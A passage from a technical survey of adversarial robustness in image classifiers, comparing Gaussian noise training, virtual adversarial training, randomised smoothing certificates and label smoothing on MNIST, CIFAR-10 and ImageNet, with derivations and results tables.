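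Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small. They also considered an attacker who can pick the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Such an attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one. They measured the required lengths for four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in subspaces ranging from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. On average, the measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction.

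Even a limited choice of direction greatly shortens the change an attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, an attacker confined to 31 random dimensions out of 3,072 needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one that works, while random noise has to be about 55 times as long.

### Error rate in noise and distance to the nearest error

With Gaussian noise, the same geometry relates a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image to the distance between the clean image and the nearest misclassified point. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a correctly classified image and a flat boundary, so that the misclassified points fill everything on the far side, which is called a half-space. As with the two training images earlier, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. If the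 boundary is a distance $D$ away, the error rate in noise is

$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

In their example, the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$, there must be an error at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from the clean image, somewhat closer than the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away. A classifier that is right on 99% of random changes of that length can therefore fail on a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

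The formula also gives the error rate that a classifier must reach in noise to be safe from a given attack. The table lists these rates for the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5. Its last column shows how many noisy copies would cross a flat boundary in 200 passes through the training set if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were exactly 0.5 from it. Ford and colleagues also used 200 passes.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Typical length of the noise | Error rate if the nearest error is 0.5 away | Errors among 10 million noisy copies |
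|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | none |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 3 |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% | about 4,300 |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% | about 230,000 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 15.9% | about 1.6 million |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, keeping the boundary at least 0.5 away requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million on noisy copies. Training can hardly push the rate that low, because a boundary 0.5 away would cause only about three mistakes in the entire run. A boundary 0.3 away would cause about 13,500, so weak noise does move very close boundaries outwards, but its effect fades once they are a few $\sigma$ away. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a boundary 0.5 away still causes a mistake on one noisy copy in 44, which is often enough for training to move it further.

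These counts somewhat understate the training signal, because cross-entropy also rises when a noisy copy comes near the boundary without crossing it. But the network can reduce that part of the loss by becoming more confident, without moving the boundary.

The budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm is harder to defend against. If all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size, an attacker with this budget can move an image 1.74 towards the boundary. To keep the boundary that far away, the classifier would need an error rate below about 2 in a trillion under noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. The permitted error rate would rise to 2.3% only at $\sigma = 0.87$. For large photographs, Ford and colleagues calculated that even at $\sigma = 0.6$ the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ to prevent every change shorter than 5 from succeeding.

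Noise-trained networks have much higher error rates than these on test images. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate around each CIFAR-10 test image for a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000, which by the half-space relation puts an error within 0.31 of the clean image. Stronger noise makes the requirement less strict but also makes the images harder to classify. A network trained at $\sigma = 0.25$ mislabelled 38% of test images with that much noise, so the error rate must have been above 2.3% for at least a third of the images.

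### How closely real networks follow the relation

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the relation on five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some were trained normally, others were trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, and one CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error and compared its distance with the predicted distance of 2.33 times that noise level.

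Most images lay close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors tended to be further away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the noise level the network could tolerate, but noise training had more effect on the tolerable noise and adversarial training on the distance. The relation therefore describes these networks well, but some training methods can move the nearest error further from an image than the image's error rate in noise would suggest.

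Individual images can also deviate considerably from the relation. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ as a miniature poodle. The relation predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image as a kind of lemur.

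A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related limit that holds for every classifier, however curved its boundaries. Let $E$ be the set of misclassified points and $\mu$ the probability that a noisy copy of an image falls in it. Then the probability that a noisy copy lies within a distance $r$ of $E$ is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r/\sigma\big).$$

This reaches one half when $r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before, so at least half of the noisy copies are within this distance of an error. A half-space meets this limit exactly, and any other set of errors with the same probability is at least as close to the typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five networks were already close to the limit. Changing the shape of the boundary would therefore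 help little, so making noisy images more robust requires lowering the error rate in noise.

The theorem applies to noisy copies, however, and a clean image can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. For example, a classifier could label everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything beyond that incorrectly. The lengths of noise vectors at $\sigma = 0.1$ vary very little around 5.54, so about 1% of them are longer than 5.71. This classifier has the same error rate in noise as the one in the earlier example, but an attacker who starts from the clean image needs a change 25 times as long. Typical noisy copies are still less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires. A classifier can therefore be highly robust on clean images and have a 1% error rate in noise, but only if its boundary curves around the image. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in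 these tests did not have such a boundary.

MNIST provides a real exception. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists small changes to every pixel. It did much worse in noise than an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
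| Pepper noise, which turns a fifth of the pixels black | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The probable reason is that nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white. A network can round each pixel to the nearer of the two, which removes every small change, however an attacker combines them. Gaussian noise also contains a few large changes, and rounding makes those worse. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the noise pushes about 5% of the pixels, or 37 of the 784, past the halfway point. Rounding is highly nonlinear, so the half-space relation does not apply. Rounding would destroy much of the content of colour photographs, because they have many intermediate pixel values.

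Ford and colleagues also proposed accuracy in noise as a check for gradient masking. They tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, such as compressing the image or randomly resizing it before classification, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check is useful because it requires no attack and therefore no gradients. But the MNIST network would fail it even though it resists the small changes it was trained for, so a poor result is a reason to test a defence more thoroughly, not proof that it is useless.

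### The sum of the eigenvalues and the largest one

The half-space relation describes one boundary, but a network with ten classes can be sensitive in several directions at once. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues explained this case and developed a training method called virtual adversarial training. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) compared it with random noise in more detail.

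Virtual adversarial training adds a penalty for any change in the predicted probabilities when the input moves by $r$. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(r) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+r)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Because $D$ has its minimum at $r = 0$, its first derivative there is zero, and for small changes

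$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^\top H r.$$

The matrix $H = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$ describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. It is the squared-Jacobian part of the curvature of cross-entropy, and statisticians call it the Fisher information matrix. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the sensitivity in the direction of its eigenvector.

For a change of length $\varepsilon$, the largest value of $D$ comes from moving along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. A change of the same length in a random direction spreads evenly over all $d$ directions, on average. The two penalties are therefore

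$$\text{worst direction: } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_1, \qquad \text{random direction: } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}{d}.$$

Miyato and colleagues write that random perturbations penalise the sum of the eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training penalises the largest. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same worst-case value and uses the leading eigenvector to generate attacks for adversarial training.

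Almost all the eigenvalues of $H$ are zero. With $C$ classes, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is a $C$ by $C$ matrix, and one of its eigenvalues is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. $H$ therefore has at most $C-1$ positive eigenvalues. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) also proves this. For a CIFAR-10 image, the predictions are sensitive to small changes along at most nine independent input directions and are flat, to this order of approximation, along the other 3,063.

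The sum of the eigenvalues therefore lies between $\lambda_1$, if only one is above zero, and $(C-1)\lambda_1$, if all $C-1$ are equal. Random noise of the same length as an attack exerts between $1/d$ and $(C-1)/d$ as much pressure to flatten the network as the attack does. On CIFAR-10, that is between 1/3,072 and about 1/341. The pressure grows with the square of the length, so noise must be between $\sqrt{d/(C-1)}$ and $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the attack to match it.

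| Data | Input values | Classes | How many times longer the noise must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 to 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 18 to 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12 to 388 |

For a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this means noise with a length of about 9 to 28, or a noise level between 0.17 and 0.5. The half-space table gives a similar range, although these eigenvalue figures come from an approximation for small changes and match only the average pressure. Where a network's output is split between just two classes, only one eigenvalue is much above zero, so the noise must be near the top of the range.

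To find the worst direction, Miyato and colleagues multiplied a random direction by $H$, a step that can be repeated for greater precision. Repeating it barely changed the test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images: 14.18% with one multiplication, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue of $H$ must usually be far larger than the second. They may be right, but the low rank of $H$ could also explain the result. A single multiplication already removes everything in the 3,063 insensitive directions, and any direction among the remaining nine may be good enough for training.

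### Random and worst-direction smoothing compared

To compare the two kinds of smoothing directly, Miyato and colleagues trained networks with the same penalty on $D(r)$ but chose $r$ either at random or in the approximate worst direction. The random version differs slightly from ordinary noise training, because it asks the network to keep its own prediction for the clean image and not to predict the correct label. These are the error rates on unmodified test images:

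| Smoothing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random directions | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Worst direction | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Both kinds of smoothing improved clean accuracy, and smoothing in the worst direction improved it more. Miyato and colleagues chose the perturbation length for accuracy on images held back from training, and the table doesn't measure how well the networks would withstand a standard attack. In their experiments with few labeled examples, larger perturbations eventually smoothed the networks too much and raised the error rate again.

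The best perturbation lengths for accuracy also seem to differ between the two methods, though by less than the eigenvalue account predicts for equal pressure. In their 2015 MNIST experiments, Miyato and colleagues searched lengths from 5 to 15 for random perturbations and from 1 to 3 for worst-direction ones. These are only the ranges they searched, and the most accurate network need not be equally smooth under both methods.

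Random perturbations also make the updates to the network vary more, because each draw gives a different training signal. On MNIST, the relative variation was up to three times as large as with worst-direction perturbations. Miyato and colleagues therefore averaged over nine random perturbations for each update, which brought the variation early in training down to about the same level. They also gave the random penalty its best weight, seven times the usual one, but it still did worse than the worst-direction penalty. Averaging more draws makes the penalty's average effect more precise, but doesn't concentrate that effect on the sensitive directions.

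Larger noise can push a classifier harder to be smooth in the directions an attacker would choose, but unless the noise is shaped to favour those directions, it pushes equally harder in all the others. At $\sigma = 0.5$, noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.5 in the attacker's direction and by about 0.5 in each of 3,071 others, some of which carry the fine features that a classifier needs for clean images. In small experiments with two-dimensional patterns embedded in 100 dimensions, Miyato and colleagues noted that random perturbations can make a network as smooth around its training points as virtual adversarial training does, but only by smoothing it everywhere, which lowers accuracy.

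## How much clean accuracy noise training costs

Protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier against attacks within the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5 requires training noise at a level of very roughly 0.17 to 0.5. Much weaker noise often leaves clean accuracy unchanged or even improves it. At the higher levels, a network may lose only a few percentage points on clean images while making many more mistakes on noisy ones. Those mistakes matter for randomised smoothing, which turns resistance to noise into a guarantee against attacks, because it classifies noisy images every time it makes a prediction.

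### Doses that help or do no harm

In July 2026, Wiemann and colleagues found that training with noise only some of the time raised clean accuracy. They trained each network in repeated cycles of five passes through the clean images followed by one through noisy copies. They also kept the updates from noisy images to 0.4 times the size of those from clean ones. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

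| Network and data | No noise | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Convolutional network, ImageNet | 74.2% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 79.9% | 80.5% | 80.0% |

The gains are small, and some could be chance, since the standard errors are 0.1 to 0.4 points. Stronger noise training reversed them. Without the limit on updates from noisy images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise fell to 72.4%, about two points below training without noise, even though accuracy on corrupted images kept improving. More frequent noisy passes could also lower clean accuracy. The main experiments didn't include adversarial attacks, so they didn't test whether noise training mild enough to preserve clean accuracy gives any protection against them.

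Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, tested a wider range of noise levels on CIFAR-10. They multiplied each input value by $1 + \kappa Z$, where $Z$ is a fresh Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the noise was proportional to the input value. Both networks they tested are weak, since good ones reach 95% or more on CIFAR-10. The first, which had a single hidden layer, did a little better on clean images at $\kappa \approx 0.2$, but its accuracy then fell steadily to 49.9% at $\kappa = 1.8$. The second, a small convolutional network, kept its usual accuracy of about 71% at $\kappa = 0.2$ and lost accuracy with every further increase.

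Ordinary additive noise is also harmless in very small amounts. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma = 0.0125$, about three brightness levels out of 255, and it labelled 95.5% of equally noisy test images correctly. At $\sigma = 0.025$ the figure was 94.8%. An ordinary network labels about 95% of clean images correctly. But these noise levels are far too weak to protect against the standard budget.

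### Strong noise on clean and on noisy images

Ford and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks with much stronger noise and tested each one on both clean and noisy photographs.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean test images | Noisy test images | Noisy training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% | 89.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% | 85.7% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% | 78.3% |
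| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% | 71.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% | 65.2% |

Even at $\sigma = 0.8$, the network lost only 3.5 points of accuracy on clean photographs. On noisy photographs, its accuracy was almost 22 points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

One reason for the small loss on clean images is that Ford and colleagues drew a separate noise level for each training image, anywhere between zero and the maximum, so the network also saw many nearly clean images. A deep network can probably tell how noisy an image is and rely on fine features only when they are readable. The two-feature classifier described earlier could not do this because it weighted its features the same way for every input. However, an attacker can exploit any fine feature that the network still uses on clean images, which may be why Ford and colleagues found that noise training improved robustness only moderately.

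Larger images can also tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, averages 49 pixels into one and divides the noise's standard deviation by seven. Noise of $\sigma = 0.4$ on the photograph is equivalent to about 0.06 on the small image. Large images are no easier to defend, though, because a change that looks the same at both sizes is about seven times larger in Euclidean distance on the photograph.

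Similar noise levels therefore lower clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) used slightly softened labels to train networks of the same design as Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' clean accuracy was 92.9% at $\sigma = 0.08$, 91.1% at 0.12 and 88.0% at 0.16. Accuracy on noisy images falls faster. Ford and colleagues measured 90.4% at $\sigma = 0.075$, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25.

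### Noisy training images and noisy test images

At $\sigma = 0.15$, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 77.5% of noisy test images and 99.9% of noisy training images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it was 62.2% of test images and 99.4% of training images. Ford and colleagues drew new noise every time they used an image, so the network could not have memorised the noise patterns and must have learned to recognise the training images behind them.

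This is further evidence that noise at these levels does not make the training classes overlap. The network lost accuracy only on the test set, because what it learned did not generalize.

This failure could occur because the noise hides features that any classifier would need to recognise a new cat or ship. It could also occur because 50,000 training images are too few to learn how to detect those features through the noise, even though they are still detectable. We can't determine from the gap between training and test accuracy how much each cause contributes.

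On CIFAR-10, noise mainly makes the network fail to generalise, but on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the network had trouble even with the noisy training images. Without noise, its accuracy was 91.5% on training images and 75.9% on test images, a gap of 15.6 points. At $\sigma = 0.8$, its accuracy on noisy training images was only 65.2%, and the gap between noisy training and test images was 11.2 points. The network couldn't rely on recognising individual training images, perhaps because there were too many of them.

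### Losses on fog and low contrast

Clean accuracy does not always reflect all the harm from noise training. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with artificial fog or reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels.

| Training | Mild contrast loss | Severe contrast loss | Mild fog | Severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
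| Ordinary | 94.7% | 85.7% | 94.9% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 86.7% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 44.2% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 90.5% | 19.4% | 91.5% | 38.0% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 76.5% | 18.0% | 78.9% | 24.0% |

The network trained at $\sigma = 0.1$ did well on mild corruptions, but under severe contrast loss it classified only 19.4% of images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Lower contrast shrinks every difference between pixel values, and fog has a similar effect. A network that has learned to ignore small differences because noise usually causes them then also ignores much of the picture. The ordinary network still uses small differences and loses only about nine points of accuracy.

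Noise training helped a great deal with other corruptions. Average accuracy on shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, rose from 59.3% to 91.8% at $\sigma = 0.1$. Across all the corruptions Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary training, 81.2% with noise training at $\sigma = 0.1$, and 74.7% at $\sigma = 0.4$.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

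Randomised smoothing adds noise when the classifier makes a prediction as well as during training. To classify an image $x$, it makes many noisy copies, runs the network $f$ on each, and predicts the class that the network names most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the outcome of this vote. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning class and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. The prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

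$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This distance is called the certified radius. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof for that case has three steps.

1. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, without changing its shape.
2. All we know about the network is that it gives the winning class to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Among all networks with that share, the worst one makes its errors where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, that ratio rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$, so the errors fill a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
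3. Even this worst network still gives the winning class to a share $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$ of the moved cloud. The share is above one half, and the vote is unchanged, as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The result has the same form as the half-space relation, with $1 - p_A$ as the error rate in noise. That relation is only a good approximation for a single network, but it is a guarantee for the vote, whatever the shape of the network's boundaries. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

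At $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is 0.58 if 99% of the noisy copies of an image get the winning label, 0.32 if 90% do and 0.06 if 60% do. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the network labels almost all of these copies correctly.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

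The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ stays slightly below 1, so the largest possible radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a larger radius requires many more copies or more noise.

### The accuracy of the vote

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The vote's accuracy was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. That is roughly 7, 17 and 30 points lower than the 74.2% accuracy of the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in Wiemann and colleagues' 2026 experiments. These figures come from a sample of 500 test images, so each could be off by a few points.

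The next table shows the robustness that Cohen and colleagues got in return, using the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Certified radius | Best $\sigma$ | Correct and certified at that radius | Clean accuracy of the same vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

In 2019, no other method could certify any radius on full-size ImageNet photographs. But the usual maximum-norm limit on attacks lets an attacker move a photograph about twice as far as the largest radius in the table. However, some robust predictions will have no certificate, because the proof assumes the worst possible network.

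The vote's accuracy on clean images is far below that of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks on clean photographs, and much closer to their accuracy on noisy ones. Although the vote is given a clean image, its network classifies only noisy copies of it, one at a time. Together the copies contain nearly all the detail of the original, because averaging 100,000 of them would remove almost all of the noise, but the vote can't use that detail because it combines only the labels. Averaging the copies before classifying them would restore the detail, but it would also restore any change the attacker had made, and the guarantee would be lost.

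The network inside the vote has to learn to classify noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include any. Mohapatra and colleagues tested the vote with ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. At least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy at both $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, one class had 98% accuracy, which means the vote gave almost every image the same label.

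The vote works much better on CIFAR-10 with noise training, but it still loses a lot of accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues reported the average certified radius over correctly classified images and the average over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Dividing the second average by the first gives the approximate accuracy in the table.

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy of the vote | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, correct images | Average radius, all images |
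|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | about 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | about 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | about 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | about 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | about 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 | about 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

More noise always increased the radius of the correct predictions but reduced their number. Averaged over all images, the radius stopped growing at about $\sigma = 0.5$, and doubling the noise to 1 lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

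### Shrinking regions and unequal classes

The table also shows that some classes lose more accuracy than others. The gap between the best and worst classes grew from about 26 points at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 52 points at $\sigma = 1$, and cats did worst at both levels. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the way a vote changes the shape of decision regions.

Suppose one class occupies a ball, another class surrounds it, and an image lies exactly on the ball's edge. Half of the image's noisy copies fall on each side of the plane tangent to the ball at that point. The ball lies entirely on one side of this plane but doesn't fill that side, so fewer than half of the copies land in the ball. The vote therefore assigns the image to the surrounding class, and the edge of the ball's region moves inwards.

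The effect gets stronger with the number of dimensions $d$, because noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Once that is longer than the radius of the ball, most noisy copies of even the central image land outside. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that with $C$ classes a ball of radius $r$ disappears completely when

$$\sigma > r\sqrt{C/d}.$$

For two classes, they calculated that a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears at $\sigma = 0.651$ in three dimensions and at $\sigma = 0.141$ in fifty. Regions that extend forever in one direction, such as cones, don't disappear, but their tips move back by a distance proportional to $\sigma$.

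The class regions of the noise-trained networks in these experiments must reach far beyond the valid pixel values. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie within a distance of $\sqrt{d}/2$ of a uniformly grey image. If the region of a class lay entirely inside that ball, the vote could not certify any image of the class at $\sigma = 0.708$ or above, whatever the number of pixels. In the experiments, the vote still certified many images at $\sigma = 1$ and some even at $\sigma = 3$.

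Noise training partly makes up for the shrinkage by teaching the network to give noisy copies the label of the original image. This pushes the regions outwards before the vote shrinks them. At $\sigma = 0.12$, accuracy was 0% on the worst class and 100% on the best without noise training, compared with about 68% and 93% with it.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the two effects don't cancel because training minimises the average loss over individual noisy copies, whereas the vote depends only on which class gets the most copies. Noise training expands the regions of compact classes more than those of other classes, and under strong noise some can expand so much that they take over other classes' regions.

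To check whether the gap arose because training used only one noisy copy of each image at a time, they also averaged the loss over more copies. The table shows the resulting accuracy of the worst and best classes.

| $\sigma$ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55–90% | 68–92% | 65–93% | 48–84% |
| 0.5 | 46–84% | 51–84% | 52–81% | 0–87% |
| 1 | 22–73% | 28–74% | 27–72% | 3–64% |

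Ten copies helped a little, 25 were no better than ten, and 50 made matters worse. An accuracy of zero for one class at $\sigma = 0.5$ looks more like a failed training run than a reliable measurement. The other results still show that averaging over more noise doesn't remove the gap.

Shrinking regions are probably only part of the explanation. Even without noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across classes. Noise may do more harm to classes that were already difficult or that depend on fine detail. A cat may be hard to tell from a dog without such detail, while a ship usually has a large shape and a plain background. The experiments don't separate this effect from the change in the shape of the regions.

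### Noise combined with softer labels

Shafahi and colleagues claimed in 2019 that noise training without a vote could match adversarial training if one also kept the network from becoming too confident. If so, strong robustness would lower clean accuracy by only a few points. They tried two ways of limiting the network's confidence.

Label smoothing replaces the usual target $t$ with

$$t' = t - \alpha\left(t - \frac{1}{C}\right),$$

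where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.95$ with ten classes, the target probability is only 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the others. Logit squeezing keeps the normal labels and adds a penalty for large class scores.

Shafahi and colleagues started from an estimate of how much an attacker must change each input value to replace the correct class $y$ with another class $j$. If the scores were straight-line functions of the input, the necessary budget in the maximum norm would be

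$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

They found that adversarial training reduces both parts of this fraction. It brings the scores closer together, which helps the attacker, but it flattens their slopes even more. They hoped to get the same result by bringing the scores together directly.

On MNIST, neither label smoothing nor noise helped much on its own. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.3. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack with two losses, and the table shows the lower result.

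| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 99.4% | 0% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 11.8% |
| Both | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Their explanation is that label smoothing alone flattens the scores only at the training images, while adding noise also flattens them nearby. Increasing the noise without label smoothing didn't achieve this, and accuracy under attack fell from 13.7% at $\sigma = 0.7$ to 1.9% at $\sigma = 1$.

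The claim to match adversarial training rests mainly on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues again attacked each network with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference between the correct score and the highest wrong score. This time they used 20 steps at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ($\sigma = 0.12$) and label smoothing | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
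| Noise ($\sigma = 0.12$) and logit squeezing | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

In the cross-entropy column, both noise-trained networks have higher clean and robust accuracy than the adversarially trained network. But the label-smoothed network's robust accuracy was 13 points lower when the attack used the score difference instead, so the cross-entropy attack had missed many errors. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about the same under both attacks.

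The network with logit squeezing was more robust until Shafahi and colleagues gave the attack more steps. Its accuracy fell from 49.7% with 20 steps to 45.3% with 40, 42.4% with 100 and 40.9% with 1,000. They acknowledged that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under these stronger attacks. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, the noise-trained network's accuracy also fell steeply, from 37.1% with seven steps to 26.0% with 200, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%. The noise-trained network was still more accurate, but the other network had been trained against a weak attack with just two steps.

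A steep drop in accuracy as the attack takes more steps suggests that the network is hard to attack partly because its gradients are not very useful to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues rejected this explanation because their attack reduced accuracy to zero when it could change the pixels without limit, but that is a weak test. At a budget of 50/255, more than six times the usual one, the network still classified 14.5% of the images correctly, which suggests that the attack was missing adversarial examples.

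The remaining 40.9% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a more varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack might lower it further. If most of it holds up under such attacks, noise with logit squeezing gives substantial robustness while lowering clean accuracy by about 4.5 points. More noise might not have increased robustness. With mild label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.2$), the lower of the two scores under attack rose from 31.3% at $\sigma = 0.08$ to 38.3% at 0.12, then fell to 36.3% at 0.16, while clean accuracy fell at every step.

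## How a gradient penalty flattens the classifier

Noise training needs so much noise because a random change hardly moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose. A gradient penalty avoids this problem by computing the direction in which the loss rises fastest and penalising the slope in that direction. But it measures the slope only at the training image, and the loss can rise far more over the full length of an attack than it would if the slope stayed the same.

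### From the attack to the penalty

For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the input:

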